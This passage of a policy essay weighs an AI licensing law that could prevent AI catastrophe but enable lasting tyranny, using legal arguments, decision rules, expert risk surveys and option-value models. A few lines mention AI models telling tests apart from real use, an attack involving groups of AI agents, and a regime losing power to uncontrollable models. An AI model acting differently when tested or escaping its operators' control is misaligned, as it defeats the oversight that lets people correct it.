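Wiblin discusses whether Anthropic was naive to resist the Pentagon. The technology writer Ben Thompson had argued that no government would tolerate a private company with so much power, so Anthropic had to submit or face destruction. Wiblin replies that Thompson may be right about how powerful governments behave, but that predictable behavior can still be wrong. He also doubts that fear of AI motivated the Pentagon, since a government with that fear would have acted against the whole industry instead of one company in a contract dispute. Wiblin is defending Anthropic's refusal, but people who expect governments to abuse their power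 should also account for that when they write laws.

Patel and Wiblin disagree less than the word "naive" suggests. Patel accepts that some regulation is probably inevitable and that it could ease the competitive pressure on companies to neglect safety. But Patel admits not knowing how to design a regulator that would not tempt a despot, and prefers bans on specific destructive uses. Wiblin thinks regulation can help or harm, depending on its details. They disagree mainly about whether legal limits on an AI agency would survive a government determined to break them.

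### Vermeule's four replies

In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, a chapter of his book on constitutions and risk, Vermeule gives four arguments against filling constitutions with precautions against government. The legal scholar Jonathan Turley (2015) disputes all four in *A Fox in the Hedges*, his review of the book.

The first is futility. Limits on power tend to fail when a government most wants to break them, and judges who fear for national security may allow it to do so. Alexander Hamilton argued that a ban on peacetime armies would not last, because Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had already needed troops to put down revolts. Anthropic's case gives Vermeule some support. MeriTalk reports that in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of a military at war.

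Turley agrees that courts have a dismal record in wartime, but replies that officials who weigh each case on its merits would do no better in a crisis. Turley also argues that broken rules don't prove rules useless, since by that logic every presidential crime would be an argument against having laws for presidents. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't make the limits more reliable, so a legislator who votes for the example law because of its safeguards should allow for the chance that they will fail.

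Vermeule's "jeopardy" reply is that a precaution against government may expose people to other dangers. James Madison wrote that any power to do good includes some discretion that officials can abuse, and Vermeule infers that the best level of abuse is above zero. Turley objects that Vermeule never says how large the other dangers are. They argue mainly about whether presidents may appoint officials without the Senate's consent during short breaks in its session. Vermeule feared that a strict rule would stop the government from functioning, and Turley answered that acting officials usually do the work while a post is empty. Turley's argument about appointments is stronger, but the danger in refusing oversight powers may be human extinction, for which there is no similar remedy.

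A precaution can also cause the harm it was meant to prevent, which Vermeule calls perversity. Hamilton warned that if Americans rejected a national government because they feared its army, the separate states would arm against one another and become more like monarchies. He also told the Constitutional Convention that Rome had been "obliged to create dictators" because its government was too weak. Similarly, a country that rejects modest oversight of AI might suffer a disaster and then give an emergency government far greater powers.

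Turley objects that arguments of this kind treat a possible outcome as a likely one. Suppose, for illustration, that the example law cuts the chance of a survivable AI disaster from 10 percent to 6 percent, and that the response to such a disaster has a 5 percent chance of ending in lasting tyranny. By making the disaster less likely, the law reduces the risk of tyranny by 0.2 percentage points. If its own powers add more than that, it makes tyranny more likely overall. The perversity reply works only if the law greatly reduces the chance of disaster or the public would be very ready to accept a dictator afterwards.

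Safeguards inside the law can backfire too. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed letting Congress renew a president's emergency powers only by larger and larger majorities. Vermeule answers that members might grant the powers more readily because they expected another vote soon. An expiry date could have the same effect on the example law.

Vermeule's last reply is that courts can deal with abuses after they happen. He quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who answered Marshall's remark about taxation by writing that the power to tax is not the power to destroy "while this Court sits". Anthropic got a remedy, but it was slow and partial. The company waited about five months for Lin's final ruling and says the designation cost it billions of dollars. Afterwards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, an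 official announced that the label still applied. A rich company can survive such a delay better than a small one. The reply fails for lasting tyranny, because a ruler whom nobody can remove has no reason to obey a court.

### Turley's case for fixed limits

Vermeule reaches much the same conclusion about constitutions as Sunstein does about regulation, that people should weigh the risks on all sides. He takes seriously the risk that a democracy could suddenly collapse into dictatorship, although he thinks it very unlikely. He also allows that a strict rule might be best in some areas, as long as people choose it after weighing those risks.

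Turley defends fixed limits partly because he distrusts how officials weigh risks. If nobody defines the risks or says how much each should count, officials can reach whatever result they already wanted and present it as neutral analysis. This is a serious problem for an AI agency, whose staff would have to guess how dangerous a model is while a government pressed them for a particular answer. A rule that forbids them to consider an applicant's politics is easier to enforce than an instruction to balance the political risks.

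Turley also suggests that if the steady growth of one branch's power threatens the constitutional system's existence, weighing that threat against everyday inconveniences is a poor way to manage risk. He values free speech and the separation of powers for themselves, not just because they make bad outcomes less likely, so on his view violating them would be wrong even if it reduced total harm.

These are good reasons not to let a president ignore the Senate for convenience. They are less decisive for the example law, because extinction would end the constitutional system and everyone's rights too. Turley also defends limits on how a government may use its powers, a more modest position than Brutus's rule against granting dangerous powers at all. A legislator could accept all of Turley's argument and still vote for the agency, if the law put some decisions beyond the agency's discretion.

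## Decision rules when every option could end in catastrophe

A legislator who accepts the precautionary case against both unregulated AI and strong oversight powers still has to vote on the example law. Decision theorists, who study how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, have proposed several rules for such cases. Some rules need only a list of possible outcomes, while others also need probabilities and a measure of how bad each outcome would be.

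In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probability of each possible outcome, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they know the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for assigning probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, treats AI as a possible case of uncertainty and asks how anyone could tell whether the chance of horrific harm from it within 50 years is 10 percent or 60 percent. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could be persuaded to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the number. Estimates of the probability of lasting tyranny have the same weakness.

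Some economists, including Milton Friedman, rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that people's choices show the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers. One could infer probabilities from the dogs' behavior, but that wouldn't mean the dogs knew the odds.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

People who use maximin compare options only by their worst outcomes, so they need to rank the outcomes but don't need to know their probabilities. Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two options. The first will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the second will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks much wiser.

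Maximin is a poor rule for everyday use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet certain conditions, most of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
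2. The people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
3. The options that maximin rejects could end unacceptably.

Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. Buying insurance fits these conditions well. He argues that cutting greenhouse gas emissions does too, because the cost is manageable compared with the damage climate change might do.

The example law meets the first condition, at least for anyone who agrees with Sunstein about the probabilities. Both threats are also realistic enough to count. It is less clear that the law meets the second condition, because strict control of AI could deprive people of new medicines and a great deal of wealth, though many would give those up to avoid extinction.

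The law meets the third condition too easily, because rejecting it could end in extinction and passing it could end in lasting tyranny. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Gardiner's argument works only if the guaranteed minimum is acceptable. In his example, the minimum is a slap on the wrist. If it were life imprisonment, someone who preferred prison to death would still choose the second option, but that option would not be safe.

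In a simplified version of the choice, extinction is possible only without the law and tyranny only with it. Maximin then supports passing the law if extinction is worse and rejecting it if tyranny is worse. The answer depends only on which catastrophe is worse, so it is the same whether the chance of tyranny is 1 in 2 or 1 in 10,000.

In a more realistic version, maximin may not favor either option. A licensed model might still cause extinction, and a country without the law might still fall to a tyrant. Both options then have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally, even if the law would halve the chance of extinction.

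Critics have made more general objections to maximin. The economist Richard Musgrave argued that people would follow it only if they were infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that people know the probabilities. He takes more seriously the objection that Gardiner's conditions make the rule trivial, since anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if they had to give up almost nothing to do so. He also imagines a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability. It might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for lesser disasters with a 90 percent chance of happening.

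Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule does not require giving up a great deal. If the probabilities of a genuine catastrophe are unknown and waiting would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it." That is hard to accept when the excessive precaution might lead to a dictatorship, and Sunstein himself warns that trying to eliminate a worst case can create serious problems, including new uncertain risks.

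*There is no core to precaution* objects more broadly to Gardiner, arguing that no single decision rule can capture what precaution means. The example law gives this view some support, since people on both sides are being cautious in the ordinary sense, but maximin can count only one side as cautious.

### Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, Sunstein (2005) tried to make Gardiner's argument useful in harder cases by dropping the second condition. He argued that people can be right to pay for a precaution even if they care a great deal about its cost. His Anti-Catastrophe Principle recommends action against catastrophes of unknown probability, at least when the cost is not huge and the money is not needed for more pressing problems.

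Sunstein's examples concern climate change. If every nation could remove the danger by paying $2 million, they should obviously pay. If removing it meant halving living standards worldwide, he would want evidence that the catastrophe had more than a minimal probability. In the meantime, he would take cheaper steps and pay for research.

He attaches four qualifications to the principle. One is that "it makes no sense" to avert a catastrophe by steps that "would create catastrophic risks of their own". Read strictly, this rules out passing the example law as a precaution against AI. It also rules out rejecting the law as a precaution against tyranny, because rejection leaves people exposed to AI. The legislature has to do one or the other, so on this reading the principle has the same defect Sunstein found in the strong precautionary principle.

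On a looser reading, officials must take the second catastrophe into account. This is sensible, but the principle has no rule for how much the second catastrophe should count. Sunstein designed it for cases with a catastrophe on one side and ordinary losses on the other.

The other qualifications require officials to choose the least costly effective means, protect those least able to bear the burden, and consider the total expense. The first is useful for the example law if an added chance of tyranny counts as a cost. An agency that could achieve the same safety by inspecting training runs should not also have the power to stop them. But if only a stop order would prevent a catastrophe, the legislature again has to compare the two dangers.

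### Minimax regret

Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is the difference between its outcome and the outcome the best alternative would have produced.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but would do some harm to animals that drink from it. Scientists disagree about whether the chemical will save the lake, or whether the lake will recover or die regardless. The death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5.

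If the chemical would have worked, doing nothing causes a regret of 7. If the chemical is useless, adding it causes a regret of 5. Minimax regret therefore favors adding it. Maximin favors doing nothing, because adding the chemical risks the worst outcome, a loss of 17, in which the lake dies and the animals are also harmed.

The same method works for the example law. The following values are invented, with extinction as a loss of 100 and lasting tyranny as a loss of 60. They ignore the ordinary costs of licensing.

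| | AI is fatal only without the law | AI is safe but the agency leads to tyranny | AI is fatal either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass the law** | 0 | −60 | −100 |
| **Reject the law** | −100 | 0 | −100 |

Maximin ties the two options because both rows have a worst outcome of −100. Minimax regret breaks the tie because a disaster that no choice would have prevented counts as zero regret. The largest regret is 60 from passing the law and 100 from rejecting it, so the legislature should pass it. If tyranny were a loss of 150 instead, the largest regret from passing the law would be 150, and the legislature should reject it.

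This makes minimax regret more useful than maximin for a law that might not work. Chisholm and Clarke defend minimax regret, arguing that it can recommend a precaution of uncertain effectiveness if going without it might cause enough damage. Hansson, by contrast, thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he considers maximin the properly precautionary rule.

Minimax regret requires more information than maximin, because people have to say how much worse one outcome is than another. In this example the extra information makes little difference, since the answer still depends on whether tyranny is worse than extinction. The rule also does not take probability into account. A legislator who thought the second column was a thousand times less likely than the first would still have to give both the same attention.

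### The expected-loss rule

If legislators are willing to estimate probabilities, however roughly, they can multiply each change in risk by the size of the loss. They should then adopt the example law if

(fall in AI catastrophe risk × loss from AI catastrophe) > (rise in tyranny risk × loss from lasting tyranny).

This turns Sunstein's break-even calculation into a rule for voting. The percentages in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

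| AI catastrophe risk | Lasting tyranny risk | When to adopt the law |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 5% to 3% | Rises from 2% to 3% | Unless tyranny is more than twice as bad |
| Falls from 5% to 3% | Rises from 2% to 5% | Only if tyranny is less than two-thirds as bad |
| Falls from 5% to 3% | Falls from 2% to 1.5% | Whichever is worse |

In the first case, the law lowers one risk by 2 points and raises the risk of tyranny by 1, so tyranny would have to be more than twice as bad as the other catastrophe to outweigh the benefit. In the second, the law lowers the first risk by 2 points and raises the risk of tyranny by 3. In the last, the conflict disappears, which could happen if the law mainly prevented tyranny by companies.

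The right-hand side of the rule should also include the ordinary benefits of AI that the law would delay. The rule treats the two catastrophes as separate events, although human extinction would rule out tyranny, but at probabilities this low the overlap is small.

Its main difficulty is that nobody knows the numbers, though ranges can help. Sunstein describes a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and will bring between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits. Officials should adopt it even if they cannot say which figure in the range is most likely. He calls this situation "bounded uncertainty".

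Suppose legislators agree that the example law would lower AI risk by 1 to 3 points and raise tyranny risk by half a point to 1 point. If tyranny is less bad than the AI catastrophe, the law is worth adopting even on the figures least favorable to it. If tyranny is more than six times as bad, the law is not worth adopting even on the most favorable figures. If tyranny is between one and six times as bad, legislators would need better estimates to decide.

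This method fails if the ranges are too wide. Sunstein's example is a technology whose harms could range from none to human extinction, and whose benefits could range from none to trillions of dollars. One old proposal is to treat every possibility as equally likely, but he considers that arbitrary. A legislator who assumes that the law could add 0 to 2 points of tyranny risk would get an average of 1, while one who assumes 0 to 10 would get 5. The choice of range could decide the vote, even though neither range has better support.

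A legislator might also reject the rule's assumption that a 1 percent chance of a disaster is exactly one hundredth as bad as the disaster. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes aversion to unknown probabilities from "risk-avoidance", the view that worse scenarios deserve more attention even when their probabilities are known. It favors risk-avoidance as the basis for precaution, and shows how people can give worse scenarios extra weight without ignoring the others. Extra weight would make the rule more cautious about whichever catastrophe a legislator thought worse, so legislators would still have to decide which one that is.

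Like break-even analysis, the rule helps legislators see whether they disagree about facts or about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on a popular podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 82 percent had contradictory conclusions. The contradictions came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about what causes what. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

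LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about the AI probabilities in the rule, and evidence could in principle bring their views closer. But podcast guests are not representative, and the study did not cover arguments that oversight could cause tyranny, where differences in values may matter more.

### Whether lasting tyranny could be worse than extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Druzin and colleagues quote, includes both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". A permanent worldwide tyranny would probably qualify, but outcomes that fit the definition are not necessarily equally bad.

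An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether lives that never begin count as a loss. Suppose the world has 8 billion people in each generation, a generation lasts 80 years, and living under a tyranny removes a tenth of what makes a life good. Suppose also that extinction destroys the full value of every life in progress at the time.

If the count includes only people who actually live, extinction takes 8 billion lives. Tyranny does harm equivalent to losing 800 million lives in each generation, so its harm equals that of extinction after ten generations, or 800 years, and exceeds it after that. If the count also includes lives that never begin, extinction causes the loss of 80 billion lives over the same ten generations, while the harm of tyranny is equivalent to losing 8 billion. Extinction is then ten times as bad, however long the tyranny would have lasted.

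The ranking changes if life under the tyranny would be worse than no life at all. Tyranny is then worse than extinction on either way of counting, and every new generation adds to the harm. This is the best argument for fearing tyranny more, and it does not require a sadistic ruler, because a ruler who no longer needed workers or soldiers would have less reason to keep people fed and healthy.

People have married, raised children and found things to enjoy under very harsh governments, and most did not think they would be better off dead. This suggests that an average life under tyranny would usually be worth living. It is imperfect evidence about a future in which nobody could hide from surveillance or escape abroad, but it puts some burden of proof on those who claim extinction would be better.

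Another argument for fearing extinction more is that even a lasting tyranny might end, because the rulers could quarrel or lose control of their machines. If a tyranny had a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing each year, it would last 1,000 years on average. That is long enough to be worse than extinction on the first way of counting above, but people would have a future afterwards.

The number of people each catastrophe affects matters at least as much as these philosophical questions. A tyranny in a country with a twentieth of the world's population would need 200 generations, not ten, to do as much harm as extinction on the first count. An AI catastrophe could also fall far short of extinction. On the same assumptions, a worldwide tyranny would do more harm within a single generation than an engineered disease that killed 80 million people.

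Legislators should therefore avoid comparing the worst version of one danger with a typical version of the other. Supporters of the example law may compare human extinction with a national dictatorship, and opponents may compare eternal world tyranny with a bad epidemic. Both comparisons could be correct for particular scenarios, but legislators need to estimate the probability of each scenario separately.

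### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

Martin and Pindyck show mathematically that it can be a mistake to prevent every catastrophe that looks worth preventing on its own. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society pays to prevent them, and each would halve the value of what people consume. They measure the benefit of preventing a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption, both today and at the future date, that people would give up to avoid it.

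If only one catastrophe threatened, people would give up 33 percent of their consumption to prevent it. If a second also threatened, they would give up 40 percent to prevent either one alone, because they would expect to be poorer and each remaining dollar would matter more to them. But they would give up only 60 percent to prevent both, less than the combined 80 percent, because a second sacrifice would be more painful after they had already given up so much to prevent the first.

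Suppose that preventing each of two catastrophes costs 35 percent of consumption. Each seems worth preventing when considered separately, because people would pay 40 percent to prevent it. Yet the best choice is to prevent exactly one, although preventing both is still better than preventing neither.

Martin and Pindyck summarize this as "benefits add, costs multiply". With a suitable measure of welfare, the benefits of several projects can be added, while their costs compound. They also show that it can be wrong to start with the most valuable project and then consider the rest. In one example with three catastrophes, if society can prevent only one, the best one to prevent is the first, but the best policy overall is to prevent the other two and accept the first. These results depend on how sharply extra losses hurt people who are already poorer. Under the common assumption that equal percentage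 losses hurt equally, judging the projects separately gives the right answer.

The basic model links catastrophes through their effect on wealth and assumes that preventing one does not change the odds of another. Martin and Pindyck extend it to policies that reduce two dangers together, such as measures against both nuclear and biological terrorism. The example law may instead make one danger less likely and the other more likely. That is a more direct reason to assess the two dangers together, and it applies even if the agency costs almost nothing to run.

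The argument about cost may still matter. An agency's budget would be tiny compared with a national economy, but giving up much of the growth expected from AI would be a large sacrifice. It might leave a country with less to spend on other protections, including protections against tyranny.

The value of preventing extinction also depends on what would happen afterwards. A law that prevents AI from causing extinction achieves less if humanity then lives under a permanent tyranny, and protecting people from tyranny achieves little if AI kills them the next year. A legislature would miss both connections if it asked one committee about AI and another about civil liberties, then simply followed whichever reported the larger danger.

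Consumption is a poor measure of either catastrophe. In the simple example, as the loss from a catastrophe approaches everything people have, so does the amount they would pay to avoid it. This makes sense for a single disaster, but it helps little in ranking extinction against a tyranny that took away people's freedom but left them rich.

### What experts have estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent estimates. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

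The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and again for "pragmatic mitigations", with organizations and governments making cost-effective efforts. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for four of the risks:

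| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures don't show that the conflict disappears under the expected-loss rule, even though both AI danger and power centralization fall, because the study used much broader categories than extinction and lasting tyranny. It counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A $100 billion loss would be serious, but far less severe than human extinction.

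The power centralization category was similarly broad. The experts were asked about AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, leading to unfairly distributed benefits and more inequality. This covers both a dictator who rules through AI and a few companies that become extremely rich, so the 18 percent is not an estimate of lasting tyranny. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their scale may have put unequal harms at the same level, since "authoritarian lock in" might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

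The fall from 18 to 11 percent is also hard to interpret. The researchers deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, so one expert may have imagined antitrust cases while another imagined licensing. The scenario also assumed efforts against AI risks in general, including power centralization. The result therefore shows that experts thought sensible policies could reduce the concentration of power, but not that an agency that could stop training runs would reduce it.

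The absolute numbers may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They cite an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. But the experts answered before the attack on Hugging Face and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, either of which might have changed their answers.

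Adding the figures would not give a total risk either, because one disaster might belong to several categories and the experts did not estimate the chance that at least one disaster would happen.

For the example law, the most important missing number is how much oversight itself would add to the risk of tyranny. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this because they did not examine the side effects of mitigations. There is also no estimate in thedavidsj's essay against severe controls on AI chips.

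Researchers could ask experts directly for the probability of lasting tyranny with and without a particular law. They would have to describe the law, including who appoints the head of the agency and which courts can overrule the agency, and they should ask separately about tyranny by a government and by a company. They would need experts on courts, coups and police states as well as on AI. The answers would still be guesses about something that has never happened, but legislators could at least see whether the experts expected the law to raise the risk of tyranny by 0.1 percentage points or by 5.

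## When both AI development and state powers are hard to reverse

The expected-loss rule treats the vote on the example law as the only one the legislature will ever hold. But legislators can vote again next year, when they may know more about how dangerous AI is. They could pass the law now and repeal it if AI turns out to be safe, or leave AI alone now and pass the law later if AI turns out to be dangerous. Either plan fails if the legislature cannot undo what it has allowed in the meantime.

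### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Arrow and Fisher studied it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of a wilderness that somebody wants to develop. A society can preserve the land now and develop it later, but it can't undo the development. If people will learn more about how much the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value that a comparison of average benefits leaves out. This is true even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

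For example, suppose a dam in a valley is worth 5 if engineers build it now and 4 if they build it next year. The untouched valley is equally likely to be worth 8 or nothing, and in a year everyone will know which. Its average value is 4, so anyone who had to make a final choice today would build the dam. Someone who can wait will keep the valley if it is worth 8 and build the dam if it is worth nothing, for an average value of 6. The OECD defines this kind of option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Delay therefore has no such value if nobody will learn anything from it.

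Sunstein turned the idea into a legal principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). If a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while gathering information. He sees the idea of option value as implicit in the National Environmental Policy Act, the US law requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their plans in advance.

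For an old forest, freezing the status quo means leaving the trees standing. With AI, the status quo is that companies keep training more capable models and no agency licenses them. Officials could freeze the technology only by acquiring new powers, and if legislators froze the law instead, the technology would keep changing. Sunstein's earlier wording is more useful here because it focuses on what legislators will still be able to prevent next year. They can prevent a later AI catastrophe only if somebody can still stop the dangerous system, and a later tyranny only if the country still has working elections and courts.

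### When the policy is irreversible too

Environmental economists faced the same difficulty with climate change. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. Pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. But a policy against pollution also requires spending that can't be recovered, such as when power companies have to install equipment to clean their smoke, which is a reason to wait. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* likewise finds that irreversible damage favors more or earlier policy, while irreversible policy costs favor less or later policy.

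The balance between them can be close. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) gives an example in which a policy to end the emission of a pollutant costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and brings expected benefits of $2.5 billion. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, society should adopt it at once. But in ten years people will learn whether the pollution does half or one and a half times the expected harm, with even odds, and in the milder case the policy isn't worth its cost. Waiting saves $1.33 billion in expected costs and causes $1.24 billion in extra damage, so it is better by about $87 million.

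Society should instead act at once if the pollutant decays at 1 percent a year rather than 2, because the damage then lasts longer. It should also act at once if reversing the policy after ten years would recover 90 percent of its cost. In a version with a wider range of possible harm, Pindyck finds that immediate action is worthwhile only if at least about three-quarters of the cost is recoverable.

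Pindyck also describes a "good news principle", which says that the value of waiting depends on what happens if the pollution proves milder than expected, because that is when society would regret having paid for the policy. The worst case still matters. Pindyck widens the range of outcomes while keeping their average the same, but discovering that the worst AI disaster was worse than anyone had thought would normally raise the average harm too, and so increase the expected harm from waiting.

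Uncertainty can be a reason to act early or to wait. The economist Charles Kolstad, whose work Pindyck summarizes, found that if a policy has no unrecoverable costs, the prospect of faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start. If some of its costs are unrecoverable, that prospect can favor either more or less pollution at the start. In Pindyck's own models, greater uncertainty always leads to more delay, because adopting the policy commits society to lower emissions from then on, while a short delay adds only a little pollution.

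That reasoning is less convincing for AI. A year's delay in cutting carbon emissions adds about a year's worth of carbon, but a single training run during that year could produce a system that nobody can control. The potential harm from policy is different too. A licensing agency's budget would be small, but a country might permanently lose its ability to remove its rulers. Pindyck admits that it may be extreme to treat all of a policy's costs as unrecoverable. For the example law, one of the main disputes is how likely a country would be to recover what it lost.

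### The example law with a chance of repeal

An example with invented values shows how the two kinds of irreversibility interact. Legislators think AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and they will find out which in a year. If it is dangerous, a licensing law is worth 10 if they adopt it now but 6 if they adopt it later, because some of the harm will already have happened. If it is safe, adopting the law now is worth −6 if they can't repeal it, or −1 if they can, because licensing will have delayed some research.

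| | AI proves dangerous | AI proves safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt now** | 10 | −1 with repeal, −6 without |
| **Wait a year, then decide** | 6 | 0 |

Let *s* be the chance that a later legislature manages to repeal an unneeded law. If AI is safe, the expected cost of having adopted the law is

*s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 6 = 6 − 5*s*.

The value of acting now is therefore

½ × 10 − ½ × (6 − 5*s*) = 2 + 2.5*s*,

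and the value of waiting is ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3. Legislators should act now only if *s* is more than 0.4. An analyst who compared acting now with never acting would miss this and recommend the law even with no chance of repeal, since 2 is better than nothing.

The threshold is sensitive to how much less the law is worth if adopted late. If late adoption is worth 8 instead of 6, waiting is worth 4, and *s* has to exceed 0.8. If late adoption is worth 9 or more, legislators lose nothing by waiting, even if repeal is certain. If late adoption is worth 4 or less, they lose nothing by acting now, even if repeal is impossible.

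The choice also depends on how likely AI is to be dangerous. If late adoption is worth 6, legislators should wait if they put that chance below 20 percent and act if they put it above 60 percent, whatever the chance of repeal. Between those figures, the choice depends on the chance of repeal.

People can also overestimate the value of waiting by using the wrong measure. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that Arrow and Fisher's option value measures what learning is worth to someone who preserves the land, while the option value that Pindyck and Avinash Dixit developed for investment measures the net value of waiting. Suppose nobody could repeal the example law. If legislators waited and learned nothing, adopting the law a year later would be worth 0 on average, because they would be as likely to lose 6 as to gain 6. If they did learn,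 waiting would be worth 3, so the knowledge is worth 3. But waiting is worth only 1 more than acting now, which is worth 2.

The value of 6 for the harm from an unrepealable law is an average of very different outcomes. The agency might become a useless bureaucracy that permanently inconveniences a few companies, or it might help a government stay in power permanently. A legislator who thought the second outcome fairly likely, or extremely bad, would use a larger number. With a harm of 20, acting now would be better than waiting only if the chance of repeal exceeded 84 percent.

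### What a year could teach

The example's assumption that a year will settle whether AI is dangerous is optimistic. As Wiener pointed out, nobody can learn from human extinction. He adds in his 2020 essay that such disasters are too vast to arouse the sympathy people feel for a single victim.

Wiener favors adaptive regulation where officials can expect to learn a lot. Some American agencies review their standards every five or ten years, and regulators can approve a new drug or vehicle in stages, extending its use as experience accumulates. But somebody has to collect the data, and businesses find it harder to invest when the rules may change. The agency in the example law could likewise license larger training runs in stages, provided that people could survive a failure at any stage.

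People can also learn from near misses. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and it gave legislators much better evidence about groups of AI agents than they had before. But evidence of danger is easier to obtain than evidence of safety. A year without a serious incident might mean that AI is safe, or that no system was yet capable of a catastrophe. Tests don't fully solve this, because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

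It takes only a modest amount of error to remove the advantage of waiting. Assume again that nobody can repeal the law, the case in which waiting looks best. If the evidence after a year is right four times out of five, legislators who follow it will adopt the law in four-fifths of the dangerous cases and, by mistake, in one-fifth of the safe ones. If a mistaken late adoption also costs 6, waiting is worth

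½ × 0.8 × 6 − ½ × 0.2 × 6 = 1.8,

which is less than the 2 from acting now. The evidence would have to be right more than five times out of six for waiting to be better.

Bad evidence also weakens the plan of acting now and repealing later. A legislature that can't tell whether AI is safe won't know whether it still needs the law, and officials who want to keep their powers can always point to the remaining doubt.

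### Whether a later legislature could repeal the law

Even without a tyrant, temporary powers can last a long time. Congress set the Patriot Act's business records provision, which the government used to collect phone records, to expire at the end of 2005, but repeatedly extended it until it lapsed in March 2020. An expiry date may well raise the chance of repeal, since supporters of the power have to win each new vote, but legislators shouldn't assume the law will end on that date. By the time of the vote, the agency would have staff and allies, possibly including large companies whose smaller rivals could not get licenses.

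A tyranny that used the agency to establish itself would be much harder to undo. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count a "stable unremovable totalitarian regime" among the existential risks from AI. But they class AI-enabled control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophic risk, from which societies can generally recover. These are definitions, so they don't establish that an unremovable regime is possible.

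Past tyrannies have ended in various ways. Army officers overthrew the Portuguese dictatorship in 1974. Spain moved to democracy after Francisco Franco died in 1975, and Romania's army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. But one family has ruled North Korea since 1948 without advanced AI.

AI enforcement would block some of the ways a tyranny can end more effectively than others. Machines that always obeyed would remove the danger of a mutiny, and constant surveillance would make it hard for officers to plot. But the ruler would still grow old, and the heirs might fight over who commanded the machines. Foreign armies could still intervene unless the tyranny already covered the world or had much better AI than its enemies. A national tyranny armed with AI might therefore be very durable but not permanent, while a worldwide one would have far fewer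 ways to end.

All this depends on whether a ruler could make AI systems obey. If developers can't reliably control their most capable models, a dictator probably can't either. A regime that relied on such models might lose power to them, but that wouldn't free its subjects. If developers do learn to control AI, the danger of losing control falls, but a ruler can rely on AI to follow orders. This is a reason to take the right-hand column of the table seriously, since an agency that nobody could abolish might be most dangerous if AI proved "safe" because it always obeyed.

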